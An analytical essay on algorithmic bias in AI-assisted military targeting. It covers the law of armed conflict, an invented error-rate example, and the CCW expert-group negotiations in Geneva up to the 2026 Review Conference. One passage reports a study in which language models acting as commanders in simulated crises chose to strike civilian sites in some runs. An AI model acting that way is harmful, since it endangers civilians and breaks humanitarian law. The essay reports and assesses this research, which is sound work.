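A system trained on few examples of wheelchair users may not recognize them as people. Software that estimates civilian numbers from phone activity may miss civilians without phones. Data from before a war also go out of date. For example, according to figures that SIPRI cites, people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during a conflict.

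Mistaking a civilian for a fighter can lead to a breach of the rule of distinction. Failing to detect civilians distorts the judgement of proportionality, the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both errors also bear on the duty to take all feasible precautions, which includes verifying targets. SIPRI considers that a commander breaches this duty by acting on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or checking further, and negligence may be enough for a breach.

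Automation bias makes such checks less reliable, but most of the evidence for it is civilian too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. In its experiment, US military cadets and members of the public do a hypothetical target identification task with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst.

Whether harm from bias breaks the law depends largely on whether the army should have foreseen the bias. Civilian studies are relevant to that question even if their error rates do not carry over to military systems. After Gender Shades and the NIST tests, an army that buys software to recognise people and never compares the software's errors across groups could hardly claim that unequal errors were unforeseeable.

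It is less clear whether a biased attack also breaches the ban on adverse distinction, which Human Rights Watch invokes. The ban certainly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners of war. Some governments and legal experts believe it also covers targeting, but SIPRI treats the question as open. If the ban does cover targeting, software that systematically overlooks a minority when counting civilians could breach both the ban and the rule on proportionality. Even if it does not, armies arguably still have to prevent discriminatory effects, because they must take constant care to spare all civilians.

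Lawyers also disagree about target profiles. Some experts thought broad markers such as age or sex are hard to reconcile with the duty to judge each person's status individually, while others thought the law gives armies wide discretion. In SIPRI's view, that discretion does not cover unreasonable criteria that cause foreseeable and systematic errors.

### An invented example

The effect of unequal errors depends on how many fighters there are. Suppose, in an invented example, that two groups of 5,000 people live in an area, each including 50 fighters. A system detects 95% of the fighters in each group but wrongly flags 1% of the civilians in the first and 5% in the second.

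On average, the system flags 47.5 fighters in each group. It also flags 49.5 of the 4,950 civilians in the first group and 247.5 in the second. About 49% of the people it flags in the first group are therefore fighters, compared with 16% in the second. If *p* is the share of fighters in a group, *d* the share of them that the system detects and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, the share of flagged people who are fighters is

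*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table shows how this share changes with the number of fighters.

| Fighters among 5,000 people | Share of flagged people who are fighters, first group | Share of flagged people who are fighters, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (0.1%) | 9% | 2% |
| 50 (1%) | 49% | 16% |
| 250 (5%) | 83% | 50% |
| 1,000 (20%) | 96% | 83% |

A civilian in the second group is five times as likely to be flagged as one in the first, whatever the share of fighters. But where fighters are very rare, most of the people flagged in both groups are civilians, so removing the bias would not be enough to make the system safe. If the false positive rate in the second group fell to 1%, about half of the people flagged there would still be civilians when one person in a hundred is a fighter. A system that performs acceptably against a military camp could therefore do very badly at the same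 error rates in a city, where fighters are a much smaller share of the people.

The example also shows that a system could make fewer errors than soldiers on average but more errors among the people most at risk. A test that combined the two groups would show only that the system wrongly flags 3% of civilians. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly flag 4% in each group. With 50 fighters in each group, the soldiers would wrongly flag 396 civilians in all and the system 297. In the second group, however, the system would wrongly flag about 248 civilians and the soldiers 198.

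### Signature strikes, Ukraine and Gaza

The nearest examples from real wars mostly concern how armies choose targets. American signature strikes were a practice rather than a piece of software, and people approved the attacks. Blanchard and Bruun cite studies of these strikes to show that concern about bias in targeting, including the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets, predates AI. It is well documented that the strikes took place, but harder to establish how often that assumption determined who was killed.

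The closest parallel to police face identification is in Ukraine. According to Privacy International, Ukrainian authorities have used Clearview AI, which holds face images taken from social media, to identify Russian soldiers and other people in battlefield photographs. The group gives no error rates for this use. Clearview supplies a name, and it becomes a decision support system only if someone uses that name to help choose a target.

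*+972 Magazine*'s account of Lavender, an Israeli decision support system, relies on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. When the article appeared in April 2024, Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and described its information systems as tools for analysts. If the officers' account is accurate, it is strong evidence that human approval can become a formality. But it doesn't compare groups, so it doesn't show whether the software recognised some less accurately than others.

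Decision-support systems are spreading. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that the United States has used them in its war against Iran to get information to commanders faster.

### Published tests

No published test of a military target recognition system appears to report errors by demographic group. The closest substitutes are tests of civilian software on related tasks.

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well a standard model located people in ordinary photographs. This is closer to the danger of undetected civilians than Gender Shades was, because the software had to find a whole person. When only a rough location was required, the model missed 1.6% of people with the lightest skin and 3.5% of those with the darkest. When a precise location was required, it missed 15.0% and 19.6%, a larger gap in percentage points. A different model, asked to locate soldiers,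 did poorly for every age group and worst for people who looked over 65. But *FACET* measured only how many soldiers the model found, not how many civilians it mistook for soldiers, which matters more for distinction.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three language models that are now out of date, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, as commanders in a simulated crisis. He ran 90 simulations of the same scenario, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. All three models attacked civilian sites in some runs, from about a sixth of runs for Gemini to two-thirds for LLaMA. The region did not significantly affect the number of these attacks, but it did affect strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as railways and power plants. Gemini, for example, chose 1.8 times as many of these in the Middle East as in the South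 China Sea.

Drinkall ran each model only ten times in each region and could easily have missed smaller differences. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have made attacks more likely. The models chose from a list that named each target, such as "refugee camp", so the experiment tests how often models choose to attack civilians, not whether they can tell civilians from fighters.

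*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested whether language models could tell battles from attacks on civilians in Nigeria and Cameroon. One general-purpose model, Gemma, mislabelled up to 18.3% of legitimate battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Adding words that cast an armed group as illegitimate changed up to 66.7% of the models' answers for Cameroon and 34.2% for Nigeria. Two models adapted to African conflicts hardly changed their answers. Although the models were classifying events rather than choosing targets, the results support the concern about transfer context bias. The same kind of model can behave differently in two neighbouring countries, and training it for the setting can make its answers much steadier.

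## What governments did with the argument in Geneva

### Race and gender in the early drafts

The GGE began its formal work on autonomous weapons in 2017. According to a UNIDIR fact sheet, delegates in the first two years discussed including gender perspectives and balancing their delegations, and bias in data sets and algorithms became a topic in 2019. The ICRC had already listed "in-built algorithmic bias" in 2018 as one reason a weapon might behave unpredictably.

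An early draft of the group's 2019 report had a paragraph on discrimination. The scholar Thompson Chengeta recalls that it warned that these weapons could worsen social injustices such as racial and gender discrimination. No government contested the paragraph in the discussion, but a new draft that evening left it out. South Africa and Canada asked why, but the paragraph did not return, and it is unclear who wanted it removed. The final report called for more clarity on "possible bias in the datasets", without mentioning race or gender.

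In 2021 seven Latin American governments, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone tried again. They argued in a joint paper that weapon systems "are not neutral", because the data behind them can "perpetuate or amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias". Eight governments, most of them from the same group, drafted a sixth protocol to the CCW, whose five existing protocols each cover one kind of weapon. Their Protocol VI would require governments to ensure that weapons "do not rely on" data sets that can have this effect. Almost any large collection of data about people can reproduce some social bias, so the draft, read literally, would prohibit most weapons that learn to recognise people.

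### The call for more research

In August 2021 the GGE's chair put almost the same words about gender and racial bias into a paper of possible recommendations, adding that such bias has "implications for compliance with international law". Acheson (2021), in *Disrupting denialism*, names thirteen governments that supported the passage, among them Austria, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and South Africa. India, Russia and the United States opposed it. According to Acheson, who campaigns for a ban, they argued that information was lacking and further discussion was needed. India also argued that programming data sets "correctly" can "remove any biases". Australia, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom accepted that data bias might be a concern in some circumstances but wanted more study first.

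Katherine Chandler, whose UNIDIR report on gender came out later that year, answered the sceptics in an article for The Global Observatory that September. The request for more research surprised her because researchers had already published so much about civilian AI. Her main example was ProPublica's investigation of reoffending scores. She wrote that the scores were twice as likely to put Black people in the high-risk category, but ProPublica's figure covers only defendants who did not reoffend. She added that the scores made women look riskier than they were, that translation software tends to choose "he" for gender-neutral words, and that women see fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs. None of these systems identifies people, and the article mentions NIST's tests of facial recognition only in its photo caption.

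Chandler also cited a review of 133 AI systems already known to be biased, in which 59 showed gender bias and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. Because the review covered only biased systems, these numbers cannot show how common bias is in AI generally. UNIDIR repeats the percentages, 44% and 26%, in its fact sheet but describes the sample only as "133 AI systems", which makes it look as if researchers found gender bias in nearly half of an ordinary sample.

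Chandler conceded that there was less research on military AI but argued that this was no reason to ignore the risk. She proposed auditing military AI by testing data sets and algorithms for different outcomes by gender, age, race and ability. Palestine had made the point about missing research more sharply in August, when it asked whether the governments that wanted more studies would stop developing autonomous weapons until the studies were ready.

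The objectors were right that direct evidence about weapons was scarce, and it still is. But the armies that own military systems can test them, which outsiders cannot easily do. The improvements that followed Gender Shades also give some support to India's argument, though companies made them only after an outside audit had measured the errors.

### "Unintended bias"

Governments discussed bias again in May 2023, when a draft of that year's report mentioned automation bias and "unintended bias". The Philippines asked for "a clearer reference" to the risks of racial and gender bias. Canada wanted the text to mention ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported them, and Mexico also wanted governments to prevent algorithmic bias rather than mitigate it. The next day's draft left out race, and the final report had none of the stronger language. It encouraged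 measures to "reduce unintended bias in artificial intelligence capabilities".

These words closely resemble American policy. A Pentagon directive of January 2023, which Blanchard and Bruun quote, commits the department to "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The directive shows that the United States accepted bias as something to correct in its own systems, though the similar wording does not prove where the GGE's phrase came from. The British defence ministry had been more specific in 2022, when it named "discriminatory outcomes resulting from algorithmic bias or skewed data sets" as a particular concern.

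Blanchard and Bruun also write, citing UNIDIR's fact sheet, that the outcome documents of such meetings do not reflect the issue of bias. UNIDIR had claimed only that gender bias was missing from the final documents of 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 report did mention bias.

The word "unintended" has a technical justification. Engineers sometimes want bias, in the neutral sense that UNIDIR's primer used. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a self-driving car that performs better in London because its developers trained it on data from there. A weapon meant for one stretch of sea might need the same kind of specialisation. *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, a 2024 post on the ICRC's blog, suggests this may be why the GGE wrote "unintended" rather than "algorithmic" bias. The post objects that a purely technical reading neglects how bias harms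 some groups more than others.

Governments argued about the qualifier again in 2024. Acheson (2024), in *Red Flags of Automating Violence*, reports that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group, challenged American attempts to qualify the terms bias and discrimination. That August the chair's draft used "unwanted bias", and according to the GGE's *Chair's summary* (2024), delegations asked him to delete "unwanted" because bias is "inherently negative". The two sides partly meant different things by "bias". A text can still mention race and gender when it qualifies the word, as ten governments, including Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines, showed in 2022 when they wrote of "unintentional social biases, including gender and racial bias".

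### The 2024 working paper

In *Falling under the radar*, Bode (2024) describes the GGE's discussion of bias at its March 2024 session as the most substantive up to then. The session included a working paper on the subject, *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*.

Accounts differ on which governments submitted the paper. Bode and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) both list six: Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. Blanchard and Bruun add Austria, Belgium and Uruguay, which makes nine. Cho's UNIDIR slides from August 2024, *What Works to Tackle Biases in Artificial Intelligence?*, count ten without naming them. Most likely, the six were the original sponsors and more governments signed after the paper first circulated.

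UNIDIR says the paper sets out ways to address bias in autonomous weapons. The chair's summary also mentions a paper listing measures to avoid algorithmic bias, but the footnote gives the number of a different paper, by Austria, apparently by mistake.

As evidence, the sponsors pointed to the growing documentation of "examples of gender and racial biases in AI" and wrote that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". Both phrases appear word for word in Chandler's 2021 article, where the second introduces the reoffending scores. The sponsors seem to have taken at least part of their case from her, including her civilian evidence, little of which concerns policing or face identification.

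*Human control, bias and risk* (2025), an InterAgency Institute project funded by Stop Killer Robots, examined transcripts of the 2024 sessions and found deadlocks over how to put human control, bias and risk into practice.

### Which governments cited which evidence

Facial recognition reached the Geneva talks mainly through researchers and campaigners. Bode's post, which discusses Gender Shades, came from a talk at a UNIDIR side event during the March session. UNIDIR's fact sheet also links to the study, but to support a claim the study did not test, that facial recognition products "do not detect certain faces".

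Acheson, Blanchard and Bruun report what many governments said about bias, but no government in their accounts cites Gender Shades, NIST's tests or a wrongful arrest. Panama came closest in August 2021, when it told the GGE that the harms were neither abstract nor theoretical. Acheson then lists harms in policing, migration enforcement and biometrics, but the list reads as Acheson's own rather than Panama's. Palestine compared weapons with civilian systems, without naming a specific one, and argued that victims of data bias elsewhere may be able to seek justice but a person killed by a weapon cannot.

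Other governments were even more general. In 2021 the Holy See worried that a self-learning weapon might mistake its targets because of "some unidentified 'bias'". In 2023 Pakistan referred to "known problems of data bias and unpredictability", and nine European and Latin American governments wanted rules to help avoid "data bias and programming shortfalls". These concerns are about reliability and would apply equally to a weapon that confused two kinds of truck. Palestine was more specific in March 2023, when it warned of "flawed profiling of human characteristics".

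One study gives a rough idea of how widely governments shared the concern. It is a close reading of 73 working papers, submissions and proposals to the GGE from 2017 to 2023, alongside recordings of the meetings and the chairs' reports. It found that the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Australia and other heavily armed states left racial, ethnic and gender bias out of almost all their papers. They wrote instead about risks such as unintended attacks, civilian casualties, loss of control and terrorists getting the weapons. The study doesn't give the percentage of papers that mentioned bias.

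*Because We Take Our Values to War* gives percentages for a different set of documents, the 45 submissions that governments sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2024. It codes each submission using the same seven categories. About 15 submissions, or a third, mention bias, while 89% stress human control and 89% raise ethical concerns. Any mention of algorithmic, racial, gender-based or data-driven bias counts, so the share that names race or gender could be smaller. The United Nations report that collects the submissions also includes a joint paper by fourteen governments, so these percentages don't exactly measure the share of governments that raised each issue.

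Governments that raise bias do not necessarily want a treaty. Canada asked for stronger wording in 2019 and 2023 and sponsored the 2024 working paper, but it wrote in its submission that year that it was "unclear at this stage what gaps" a new instrument would fill. Russia saw "no convincing grounds" for new limits of any kind, and Israel considered existing law sufficient.

Attendance also affects whose concerns the GGE hears. No Black-majority African country was present at the first meeting of the May 2023 session. Five African countries attended at some point that week, but only Algeria and South Africa spoke, both briefly. Many small states have not joined the CCW or cannot afford to send delegates to Geneva. At their own conference that September, Caribbean governments declared that autonomous weapons should not deepen discrimination by "race, ethnicity, nationality, class, religion,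 gender, age, or other status", which was more explicit than anything in a GGE report up to then.

### The December 2025 draft and the September 2026 report

From 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on. The table compares the wording on bias in the drafts and reports up to December 2025.

| Text | Wording on bias | Names race and gender? |
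|---|---|---|
| Early draft of the 2019 report | A warning about racial and gender discrimination | Yes |
| 2019 report | "possible bias in the datasets" | No |
| Chair's paper, August 2021 | "social biases, including gender and racial bias" | Yes |
| 2023 report | "reduce unintended bias" | No |
| Chair's draft, August 2024 | "reviews to detect possible unwanted bias in data sets" | No |
| Chair's draft, December 2025 | "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias" | No |

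The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) went further than the 2024 draft, under which governments only had to look for bias in their data. Governments would now try to prevent bias, as Mexico had wanted in 2023, and data sets became only one example of where it can arise. A separate clause covered automation bias. But both clauses were in a list of things governments "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations", so neither would create a new legal duty. The 2025 draft also provided for testing in realistic conditions, but not for comparing errors between groups of people.

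Another clause in the December draft might do more about bias, although it doesn't mention the subject. Under it, governments should "restrict their use to military objects" to keep human control over the weapons. Taken literally, this would stop armies from using the weapons against people and remove most of the danger of mistaking a civilian for a fighter. Some of that danger would remain where a building becomes a target only because of how people use it.

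The December wording was provisional, since the group had agreed that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text from 5 June, a draft final report from 7 July and a revised draft from 3 September. The GGE adopted its report by consensus the next day, according to the chair's remarks in a meeting transcript (United Nations, 2026). Quoting the December clause as the final wording on bias would therefore be wrong.

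The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had reached consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not yet public. The CCW has 128 members, but far fewer usually attend, and 75 came to the August 2024 session. Governments could also still disagree about what they had adopted by consensus. In a UN-transcribed statement on the final report, Türkiye insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

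### What general wording leaves out

An army could satisfy a clause about "unintended bias" by making its software more accurate on average, even if it remained much less accurate for some groups than for others. If the text named race and gender, an army would find it harder to claim that it had dealt with bias without comparing errors by race and gender. Naming them would also distinguish unfair treatment of people from technical faults, such as a sensor that performs badly on unfamiliar soil.

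The word "unintended" creates a second gap, because the clause does not cover deliberate profiling. The rule of distinction would still prohibit attacks on civilians, but governments would have to rely on that rule instead of the clause. In a 2017 paper, the United States wanted prohibitions to concentrate on "intentional wrongdoing" and set "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" apart. The clause instead addresses unintended bias, so the two approaches could in principle complement each other. Neither helps much when an army knows that its software misjudges one group more often and uses it anyway.

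There is a reasonable case for general wording, because any list leaves someone out. The Philippines' request to name race and gender would have omitted the wheelchair users and religious minorities who appear in some of the best examples of how a weapon might go wrong. General wording also avoids making a claim about weapons that so far rests mostly on civilian evidence, and it may be the only wording that a body working by consensus can agree on.

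The objection about lists is easy to answer, though. The 2021 passage referred to social biases "including" gender and racial bias, which left room for others, and Canada's version added age and disability. Governments could draft a clause that keeps the word "unintended" and lists such biases as examples, and use it to ask armies to compare their systems' errors across those groups. The comparison would matter most, because it would produce the evidence that India, Russia and the United States found missing in 2021.

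### The November 2026 Review Conference

The GGE's mandate ended with the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that in October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol. Blanchard and Bruun list five of these seven states as sponsors of the 2024 paper on bias. The October proposal contained no specific prohibitions. Negotiators would have built on the elements that the GGE had agreed in September, so the way those elements deal with bias would have been the starting point for a treaty.

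Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of fifteen days of talks a year in 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold (2026) also reports, in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) reports that diplomats at the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Instead, they gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Governments that want the text to include race and gender can raise them again in those talks, but under the consensus rule a single objection is enough to keep them out.
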